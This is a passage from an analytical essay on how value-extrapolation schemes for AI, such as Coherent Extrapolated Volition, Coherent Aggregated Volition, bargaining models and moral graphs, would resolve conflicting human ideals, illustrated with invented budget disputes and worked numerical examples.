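A defender can also proceed in small steps. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested starting with improvements that almost anyone would trust, such as removing a person from danger, and letting the slightly improved person choose the next step. This is close to Yudkowsky's picture of climbing from the foothills. It works well while the steps are obvious, but small steps could also make Ruth selfish if she read the novel one chapter at a time and each slightly more selfish Ruth chose to continue. The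 commenter granted that even simple steps involve value judgements, and that different ways of idealising a person could favour different sides of an inner conflict.

Having several possible ideal selves is less of a problem for CEV than for a theory that defines "right" as the result of extrapolation, because CEV needs only a useful answer. But a person can wait and decide whom to become, while an AI that extrapolates Ruth today has to predict her decision. If she would decide differently after a bad night or after reading a good book, the prediction still leaves several possible ideal selves, which it was meant to narrow down.

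A philosopher writing in *Synthese* in 2022 tried to turn this need for choice into a solution. Greenie, the paper's invented agent, wants health, friendship and interesting work, but most of all she wants to protect the environment. Her ideal selves include a conservationist on a tropical island, a climate scientist in New York, a banker in Brussels who invests in green technology, and a terrorist who blows up power stations. All are fully informed and consistent, yet the conservationist is horrified by the terrorist, who despises her comfortable life.

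Choosing the ideal self most like the present Greenie would not settle the matter. Counting the desires they share may favour a different self than giving more weight to the strongest ones. It is also doubtful that resembling Greenie's present desires is a merit if they are confused enough to need improvement. A vote among the selves would probably favour a moderate career, but Greenie could not work out the result, and she might not care about it if she could.

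The *Synthese* paper proposes that Greenie should do what her chosen ideal self would want, where the chosen self is the one she would pick if she could see them all. This is like appointing a trustee, who then acts in her interests without taking orders from her. Greenie's ignorance can do little harm to the choice, because every candidate is already informed and consistent. This answers the worry that it is odd to leave the choice to her when her confusion was the reason for idealising her.

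This makes Greenie's good depend on something she cares about, which is what Rosati asked for. But the terrorist is also a candidate. In the paper's example, Greenie looks at that life and thinks it is what she had been looking for all along. Her choice might be sincere and still terrible for the people near the power station.

### An adviser that has to pick a self

Designers of AI advisers face a practical version of this choice. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon* (Lang, 2025) considers advisers that help people live better by their own standards. Such an adviser would keep one model of who its user is and another of who they hope to become, and give advice that helps them become more like the second. Lang warns that the hoped-for self may be vague, romanticised or contradictory, and usually changes over time.

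Suppose a lapsed vegetarian's generous host offers him meat, and he asks his adviser whether to eat it. The adviser reminds him that he hopes to be a vegetarian again. He replies that he doesn't want to be one. The adviser may have misunderstood him from the start, his values may have changed, or he may be making excuses because the food smells good. Lang calls the difficulty of deciding whether to accept his reply the *Anchoring Problem*. If the adviser "drops anchor" and keeps to his earlier values, it may hold him to an ideal he has outgrown. If it "chases the horizon" and accepts every revision, it will help him abandon his ideals whenever they become inconvenient.

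What the man says is some evidence. If he says he never cared about vegetarianism, the model was probably wrong, and if he says he no longer does, he has probably changed. But people who are fooling themselves say the same things. Lang recommends that the adviser normally support the values the user has endorsed on reflection, while reasoning with him about any change. The adviser should ask for more justification when a change is sudden, large and poorly explained, but should not overrule him.

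This seems sensible for the vegetarian, who can take a day to think and argue back. It would be less reliable for Ruth, who could fluently defend her new selfishness with reasons the novel has given her. A demand for reasons favours people who can give them, and Huck Finn would do badly because all his arguments favoured handing Jim over. Lang mentions Huck as someone whose unendorsed feelings may be the start of a better outlook, so the adviser should not always side with the endorsed view.

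CEV would face the same problem, but with no user to ask. It could predict how a conversation with Ruth would go, but the prediction might depend on whether the imagined conversation took place before or after she read the novel.

### Comparing two people who could each turn out differently

Full idealisation widens a disagreement when people's ideals are farther apart than their present wishes, but this rule assumes that each person has one ideal. If Ana and Boris each had several possible ideal selves, hers might spend anywhere from 40 to 90 per cent on relieving need, and his from 10 to 60. Their ideal selves could then agree on any figure from 40 to 60, or be as much as 80 points apart. Ana and Boris's present wishes are 10 points apart, and an AI could be certain that idealising them would widen that gap only if their closest ideal selves were more than 10 points apart.

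Ruth's reading shows how such a range can arise without anyone making a mistake. Suppose her neighbour Tom, who gives away 30 per cent of his spare income, reads the same two books and they affect him in the same way. He and Ruth begin 20 percentage points apart. The table shows what each would give after reading both books.

| | Tom reads the novel first | Tom reads the memoir first |
|---|---|---|
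| Ruth reads the novel first | Ruth 45, Tom 35 (gap 10) | Ruth 45, Tom 25 (gap 20) |
| Ruth reads the memoir first | Ruth 35, Tom 35 (gap 0) | Ruth 35, Tom 25 (gap 10) |

The order in which Ruth and Tom read the books determines whether their disagreement disappears, halves or stays the same. Yudkowsky wanted people to grow up together, which might mean giving everyone the same books in the same order, but here that only halves the gap. An AI searching for agreement could choose the one combination of orders in which Ruth and Tom both give 35 per cent. Ruth could fairly object that another version of her, who had read the same books in a different order, would have given 45.

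## What extrapolation schemes do with conflicting ideals

Ruth and Tom might end up giving the same amount if the AI chose the right order for their reading. The AI could not bring Ana and Boris to agree this way if each has a single ideal self. Ana's would spend 90 per cent of their society's common resources on relieving need, Boris's would spend 10 per cent, and nothing they could still learn would bring them closer. The AI has to choose how to respond, even if it chooses to leave the budget alone.

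### Acting only on agreement

Leaving the budget alone is roughly what the AI would do under Yudkowsky's rules for CEV, since it acts only where extrapolated wishes cohere. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, because ruling out a narrow range of futures leaves people far more choices than steering humanity into such a range.

If Ana and Boris each prefer figures closer to their own, their ideal selves agree that less than 10 per cent is too little for relief and more than 90 is too much, so the AI could rule out those figures. But their present selves, who want 55 and 45, would both reject everything below 45 or above 55. Idealising them shrinks the range they agree to rule out from 90 percentage points to 20.

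The society still has to pass a budget. If the present Ana and Boris decide, they will settle on spending near 50 per cent on relief. But suppose last year's budget, which spent 10 per cent on relief, continues until people agree to change it. Boris's ideal self then gets exactly what he wants without persuading anybody. An AI that waits for agreement therefore favours whoever is content with things as they are.

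Yudkowsky also planned for the possibility that people agree about almost nothing. When extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem pending instead of guessing, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, so that the attempt fails visibly and safely. He accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent, and he thought that changing the question to get an answer would defeat the purpose of asking. He would let the AI try a few plausible ways of extrapolating people, but the search had to be small and stop at the first adequate result. Arbital supports such limits on the grounds that, if designers made a dozen attempts, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

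If an AI safely stops because extrapolated wishes fail to converge, other people could still build a very powerful AI by some other method. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, thought the wishes would probably fail to converge, because a prediction yields a range of possible futures and no single wish may hold across all of them. (SIAI was the Singularity Institute, which published Yudkowsky's proposal.) Hibbard preferred a machine that recognises human happiness and unhappiness, combines everyone's into one measure with extra weight on unhappiness, and keeps interacting with people as it learns. Such a machine would always produce a figure for the budget, but it would take account of Ana's ideal only to the extent that falling short of it made somebody unhappy.

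Arbital is more hopeful. It argues that if people's wishes don't cohere on anything, the designers have probably chosen a silly definition of extrapolation, since there must be some way to help a large group of people, even if only by feeding those who are starving. The example of Ana and Boris supports this, because even Boris's ideal self would spend 10 per cent on relief, but that agreement does less for people who need the other 80 per cent.

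Yudkowsky had doubts about his rules within two days of writing them. If humanity had to reach a compromise before it could change the programmers' first procedure, it might be stuck with that procedure for good. The requirement to compromise is itself a rule, so people would have to compromise on how to remove it. He therefore demoted the rules about agreement to suggestions for a pleasant world to live in, and considered letting a sufficiently strong majority rewrite the starting procedure completely. This would make the programmers' mistakes easier to correct, but it would remove much of a minority's protection.

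### What could stop a majority

In Yudkowsky's example, the selfish 80 per cent of humanity could exclude the decent 20 per cent from later decisions. He conceded that they might also make sure the 20 per cent grew up to be just as selfish. A correspondent, Christian Rovner, said this made him uncomfortable.

One remedy is to write some rights into the AI, but Yudkowsky replied that the AI could learn about an inalienable right only from the people who believe in it. He argued that if most extrapolated people did not believe in the right, enforcing it would give a minority power over everyone else. Rovner answered that he wanted people to have power only over themselves, but Yudkowsky thought that this too was a choice about how everybody should live. He guessed that humanity would adopt a bill of rights once it had the chance, but he expected that if he wrote ten rights himself, he would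 get at least three wrong.

Yudkowsky tested this refusal with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are clever and afraid of making a mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building such an AI. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be pointless. They need advice that he would accept and that would rescue him from errors he can't see, so they tell him to extrapolate himself, and to include the rest of the world in case he is beyond help. Yudkowsky thought that the al-Qaeda programmers should follow the same advice, and that he should too.

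This is a good argument against a long list of one's favourite principles, but a weaker one against a short list of protections that every side would want its rivals to include. The terrorists might well ask the American to make sure that nobody tortures Muslims, whatever a majority of extrapolated people thinks, and he could ask them to do the same for Jews.

Instead of rights, Yudkowsky proposed a *Last Judge*, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or veto it, but could not adjust what the AI did. After a veto, the programmers could try something else, such as extrapolating one idealised generic human being. This would end the conflict between different people's ideals because only one person would be extrapolated. He allowed about three attempts, because anyone who kept rejecting outcomes until a pleasing one appeared would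 in effect be choosing the future.

A judge also has ideals, which might lead them to reject a good future. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build such an AI and are horrified that nobody in the future it predicts dies gloriously in battle. A judge who shared the majority's ideals might approve a terrible future, because the treatment of the minority would not look like a mistake.

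Arbital later suggested a more elaborate check:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone.
2. It extrapolates only the people who contributed to building it, and they accept or reject the first result as a whole.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out those parts of people that would ignore other people's wishes if they had the power to.
4. The contributors vote on the new result, and if they reject that as well, the AI shuts down.

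People who lose their influence at the third step have little reason to complain, because they would have ignored everyone else. The check would exclude Caligula and probably most of Hare's fanatics, but it would not help with Ana and Boris, who both care what other people want. It also gives the builders a veto that nobody else has, although one of Yudkowsky's reasons for consulting all humanity was that the builders deserve no more say than anyone else.

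Another way to protect minorities would be to start from each person's separate wishes. Yudkowsky called this a "one-way hatch", because people wishing separately could not later return to a shared procedure. He would have started with individuals if they could move to a shared procedure but not back again. But a shared procedure also contains a one-way hatch, because once 80 per cent of humanity has excluded the other 20 per cent, the excluded people can't vote to return.

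### Leaving the ideals out

If the problem comes from people's ideals, designers could leave out the clause about the people we wish we were, as Arbital's version of CEV does, and rely on knowledge, arguments and self-knowledge. If neither facts nor arguments change Ana's and Boris's positions, they stay at 55 and 45, and the AI can rule out most of the scale.

They stay there only if they don't use the self-control that this version also gives them. Ana thinks she enjoys the opera too much, and if she reduced that enjoyment, she would move toward 90 again. To keep her at 55, the designers would have to leave out self-control as well. The AI would then extrapolate a well-informed Fred who still hated Steve.

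Leaving out the clause also loses the agreement that ideals sometimes produce. In the version of the paper's story where Ana resents museums and Boris is vain, an AI without the clause would count both the resentment and the vanity, so the gap would stay at 80 instead of shrinking to 10.

Goertzel went further and dropped extrapolation altogether. *Coherent Aggregated Volition* proposes that an AI combine the goals and beliefs that people actually have. It includes beliefs because what a person means by a goal depends on what they believe. The AI searches for a single set of goals and beliefs that scores well on logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to the sets people hold, and support from evidence. The combined set would not include Fred's wish to kill Steve, since hardly anyone else shares it, but it might well include a hatred that most people share.

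Goertzel admitted that his scheme would keep more of humanity's bad side than CEV would. He suggested that the AI could take people's goals only when they were in a reflective frame of mind, to avoid including anyone in a rage. In favour of his scheme, he reported experiments with a reasoning program that repaired inconsistent beliefs one at a time. The program sometimes ended up with beliefs very far from its original ones, even when a consistent set was close to them. Extrapolating a confused person step by step might do the same. An AI that searched directly for a consistent set near people's present views would be less likely to end up far from those views.

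For Ana and Boris, the scheme gives a figure of about 50, which both would accept today. Ana's wish to be more compassionate is one of her present goals, so the AI would count it, but only as one goal among many. She could fairly complain that the AI had also counted her love of opera houses, which she is trying to overcome.

The figure also depends on what kind of average the AI uses, which Goertzel left open. Suppose a third citizen, Mirela, wants to spend 20 per cent on relief. The AI would choose 45 per cent if it minimised the total distance from the three wishes, 40 if it minimised the total squared distance, and 37.5 if it minimised the largest distance. *Coherent Aggregated Volition* presents such choices as an advantage, because different groups could use the method to produce different goals for an AI and then argue about them. That might suit several AIs with different owners,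 but if one AI acts for everyone, one group's goals have to prevail.

### Splitting the difference or tossing a coin

An AI could also extrapolate people fully and then average what their ideal selves want. For Ana and Boris this again gives a budget of 50, which they could have agreed on without an AI. Both would be satisfied with it now, since it is only 5 points from what each currently wants. But the AI is meant to follow their ideal wishes, and the budget is 40 points from what each would want ideally.

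If no single kind of juice suits both people who ask for it, Arbital suggests that the helper find a kind that one likes and the other doesn't mind much, and toss a coin to decide who gets their favourite. The AI could likewise toss a coin between budgets of 90 and 10. Whether this is better than compromise depends on how much worse things get for each person as the budget moves away from their ideal.

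If the loss grows in proportion to distance, compromise costs each of them 40. The coin toss costs each either nothing or 80, which is also 40 on average. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, compromise costs 40², or 1,600, while the coin toss costs half of 80², or 3,200. More generally, if the loss is the distance raised to the power *k*, then

average loss from the coin toss = 2^(*k* − 1) × loss from compromise

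Compromise is therefore better than the coin toss when *k* is more than 1, and worse when *k* is less than 1. People have a low *k* when a small departure from their ideal is nearly as bad as a large one. If Boris thinks half a cathedral is worth hardly more than none, he would rather have an even chance of a whole one. If Ana thinks the first cuts to relief only inconvenience people and the last ones kill them, she would much prefer the compromise.

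Extrapolation could also lower *k*, because a Boris who lived for great buildings might regard a smaller cathedral as a betrayal. It could then both push people's wishes apart and make them less willing to compromise.

### Bargaining between ideals

Averages and coin tosses settle each disagreement separately, but people with several disagreements can often do better by giving way on some to get what they want on others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a parliamentary model for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right, in which delegates for each theory bargain and vote. Arbital applies the idea to a whole population. A delegate who cares a great deal about one question can use most of their limited influence on it. Even a small number of vegans, for example, might get strong protection for animals, because most other people would have little reason to resist once they had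 everything else they wanted.

Suppose Ana and Boris also disagree about how much of the coast to leave wild. Ana wants 90 per cent, and Boris, who would like to build harbours, wants 10. A point of the relief budget matters three times as much to Ana as a point of coastline, and the reverse is true for Boris. If they split both questions at 50, each loses 3 × 40 on the question they care about more and 40 on the other, or 160 in all. If Ana instead gets her way on relief and Boris gets his on the coast, each loses 80 on the question they care about less and nothing on the other, which is half of what they lose by splitting.

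Ord's *Moral Trade* introduced that term for exchanges that leave both parties thinking the world is better or their moral obligations are better satisfied. In Forethought's essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill think such trade is a more likely route to a very good future than agreement about values. Very capable AI could make contracts reliable and negotiation easy. People might also find what Moorhouse and MacAskill call hybrid goods, which satisfy two views at once. For example, a group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom might create a society of people who are both very blissful and very wise.

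A hospital built to stand for a thousand years might be a hybrid good for Ana and Boris. Her ideal self wants 90 per cent of the money to relieve need, and his wants 90 per cent to go on great works. Both can be satisfied only if at least 80 per cent of the budget serves both purposes. This may be possible for a while, but a society needs a limited number of magnificent hospitals, and much of relief consists of food and rent, which are not great works.

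Trade may help people least when they care about the same thing. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both think worship is what matters but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie seems to have more in common with Bob, but she can gain more by trading with Claudia, since nobody can worship both gods at once. Ana and Boris could trade only because they cared about the coast as well as the budget. If extrapolation makes people more single-minded, more of them may end up like Annie and Bob.

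Bargaining also rewards threats. In another of Forethought's examples, Bob cares about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whatever Bob does, the world is worse by his standards than if he had never met her. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the value of the future, because terrible things may take fewer resources to produce than good ones, or may matter more.

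Some people would not even need to make a threat. In Bostrom's original version of the parliament, if the delegates fail to agree, a random draw makes one of them dictator. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing what this does when a few people sincerely want others to suffer. Suppose that 1 per cent of the population would create a hell for everyone else, that hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good, and that any other dictator would create heaven for all. For an ordinary person, the draw is then worth

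0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

Ordinary people would rather have a future worth nothing than take part in the random draw, so the 1 per cent could demand all the world's resources in return for hurting nobody. Arbital accepts this as enough reason not to start negotiations from such a draw. Jonathan Edwards's saints, who rejoice at the torments of the damned, suggest that an ideal could put someone in the 1 per cent.

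The alternative is to start from some other arrangement, but each one favours somebody. Starting from what people own now favours the rich, while starting from equal shares takes a lot from them.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers when people should bargain, and points out that some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Suppose two great powers each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. If each cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, so that going from 10 to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000, it values the gamble only as much as a guaranteed 100 units. Both would much rather split the total and have 5,000 each. Once one power knows it will win, it no longer has this reason to share.

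Ana and Boris could make a similar deal. If neither knows whether most extrapolated people would side with her or with him, both may prefer a guaranteed 50 to the risk of losing. But they would have to agree before the AI extrapolated anyone, so their present selves would bind the improved selves whose judgement CEV is meant to follow. The essay acknowledges that early agreements in general carry this danger, since people make them before they have had time to reflect, and leaves open how many would be worth the risk.

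### A domain for each ideal

Ana and Boris could avoid bargaining by dividing the society in two. Her half would spend 90 per cent of its resources on relief, and his would spend 10 per cent. If each cares only about what happens in their own half, both get what they want. People who share neither ideal could found a third society.

Separate domains work for the swimmer and the contemplative, whose ideals concern only their own lives. But Ana probably still cares about hungry people on Boris's side of the border. If she cares equally about both halves, she loses nothing in hers and 80 points in his, an average of 40, which is no better than the compromise. If her loss grows with the square of the distance from her ideal, she averages 3,200, as she did with the coin toss, and would prefer one society that spent 50. Separate domains fail in this way whenever an ideal prescribes how everyone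 should live.

The domains would also need some common rules, which Strawson thought any society of people with opposed ideals needs. Somebody would have to decide whether a child born in Boris's half may leave it, and at what age. People in Ana's half may think the answer is obvious and that Boris is wrong about it.

A more modest scheme keeps everyone in one world but gives each person a say over wishes that concern them. Where nine tenths of a country despise a small sect, the majority's wish to punish its members would count only if those members had some real influence over whether the AI adopted it. The rule would also stop the people who want to create a hell for others, however sincere they were. It protects individuals from a group that gets what it wants at their expense, and coherence within the group, however strong, cannot provide that protection.

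It is hard to decide whom a wish concerns. Boris does not want to hurt anyone, but if he gets his way, some sick people will go without treatment. If his wish concerns them, then nearly every decision about money concerns nearly everybody, and the AI still faces the original conflict. If a wish concerns only the people it is aimed at, the sick have no special say, and Boris can neglect them but not punish them. The same problem arises with the Sabbath-keeper who wants restaurants closed, because he and the cook will disagree about whether his wish is about her or the day.

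The programmers would have to settle this before the AI extrapolated anyone, and Yudkowsky refused to make that kind of decision for humanity. He once held the libertarian view that nothing should affect a person even slightly without their consent, but he came to doubt it because he thought much of human nature would disappear if such effects did. That is a reason to keep the protected area small, but it seems a poor reason to have no protection against torture.

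### Asking people which values are wiser

The schemes described so far either predict what people would want after improvement or take what they want now. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried something in between by asking people which changes of values are improvements. They wanted to train chatbots with a guide that anyone could inspect. They objected that CEV treats people as black boxes whose wishes an AI has to guess.

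They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for their own sake. Suppose you are looking for a restaurant where you can catch up with an old friend. You check that it is open only because you have to. You also look for a place where the two of you can talk intimately, because that is part of what you cherish in friendship. Only the second criterion reflects a value.

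Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and politics. Each chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl asking what to do about a pregnancy, a parent asking how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used. A separate chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, interviewed the participants about what matters in answering the question. When they replied with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made or people they admired. It then wrote a card describing the value, and 97 per cent of participants arrived at one.

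Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The result, which they call a *moral graph*, had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the wisest values, they used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives an arrow more weight when it comes from a value that itself ranks highly.

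Participants liked the process, which typically took 15 minutes. Of them, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their own value had ended up in a fair place, though others had often judged another value wiser. Three quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. The ranking seemed to reflect relevant experience. Women who had considered an abortion most often mentioned "Informed Autonomy", which rose in the ranking as more people took part, although it fell slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. About 4 per cent of the time, the researchers found a conflict that nothing resolved and left it out of the graph. They found only one small cycle, in which each value counts as wiser than the one before it and the first counts as wiser than the last.

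This is much more agreement than one would expect on abortion. The method does help people see past words they use differently. For example, "honesty" can appear as separate cards about admitting the limits of one's evidence, avoiding misunderstanding, or speaking from the heart. Nadia and Piotr might find that they want different kinds of honesty from a colleague, or that each can accept a card describing when loyalty should give way.

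But several features of the study made agreement easier. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. All the participants were American. The 85 values form 3,570 possible pairs, and at most 3 per cent of these have an arrow, although many of the rest belong to different situations and may never compete. Participants were also deciding how a chatbot should advise someone else. People who want opposite abortion laws may still agree that the chatbot should answer a frightened girl patiently.

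The moral graph also changes who decides what counts as an improvement. Under the wished-for-self clause, the AI changes Huck Finn by his own standard, whereas in a moral graph he would be one participant among many. If the others came from rural Missouri in his day, most would surely agree that a boy who moved from pitying Jim to respecting the property rights of Jim's owner had become wiser. A majority can therefore make the same mistake as Huck, even if it may be less eccentric than a single person.

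For Ana and Boris, the best result would be a third value that balances theirs. Her card might be about noticing who is going without, and his about asking what will still be standing in three hundred years. Participants might judge that building things people in need will use for centuries is wiser than either. If no such value wins a majority, the graph has a gap, and even if one does, it doesn't determine what percentage to spend. Klingefjord and colleagues expect some questions to be about power, where one side can win only if the other loses. They have no solution of their own for these questions and suggest giving people separate AI models or holding a vote.

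All three joined a larger group for *Full-Stack Alignment*, which extends the approach from chatbots to companies, markets and governments. The group wants AI systems to use structured descriptions of values that distinguish what people lastingly care about from tastes, fads and addictions. It does not want to impose a single picture of a good life, and it compares these structures to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without dictating what people say. The group describes the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

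Even a grammar of values can favor one ideal over another. Strawson's list of ideals included a life devoted to refining one's taste for luxury. A system has to classify this as a value or a mere taste, and an ascetic and a lover of luxury will disagree about the right classification.

### The schemes side by side

The table shows the results for both versions of Ana and Boris's story under the schemes that give definite results. Figures are percentages spent on relieving need, and "open" means that the AI rules out everything outside the range and leaves the choice within it to people.

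| Scheme | They want 55 and 45; their ideal selves want 90 and 10 | They want 90 and 10; their ideal selves want 60 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| CEV | Open from 10 to 90 | Open from 50 to 60 |
| CEV with knowledge and arguments only | Open from 45 to 55 | Open from 10 to 90 |
| Coherent aggregated volition | About 50 | About 50 |
| Average of the ideal selves | 50 | 55 |
| Coin toss between the ideal selves | 90 or 10 | 60 or 50 |
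| Separate domains | 90 in hers, 10 in his | 60 in hers, 50 in his |

The wished-for-self clause leaves 80 points open in the first version and 10 in the second, and removing it has the opposite effect. Designers who wanted as much agreement as possible would need to know which version is more common before deciding whether to include the clause. Or they could have the AI try with and without the clause and keep whichever produced more agreement. In the first version, though, that would mean following the present Ana and Boris, who agree because of what each regards as a weakness.

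People's ideals may also lead them to prefer different schemes. The Boris who thinks half a cathedral is worthless would choose the coin toss, and Ana, who most fears the last cuts to relief, would choose an average. A fanatic would reject any scheme under which he could lose. Yudkowsky hoped to ask an improved humanity which procedure it wanted, but an AI needs a method for combining people's answers before it can ask them. He accepted that the programmers have to supply the first method, and that their choice might have a huge effect on humanity's future.
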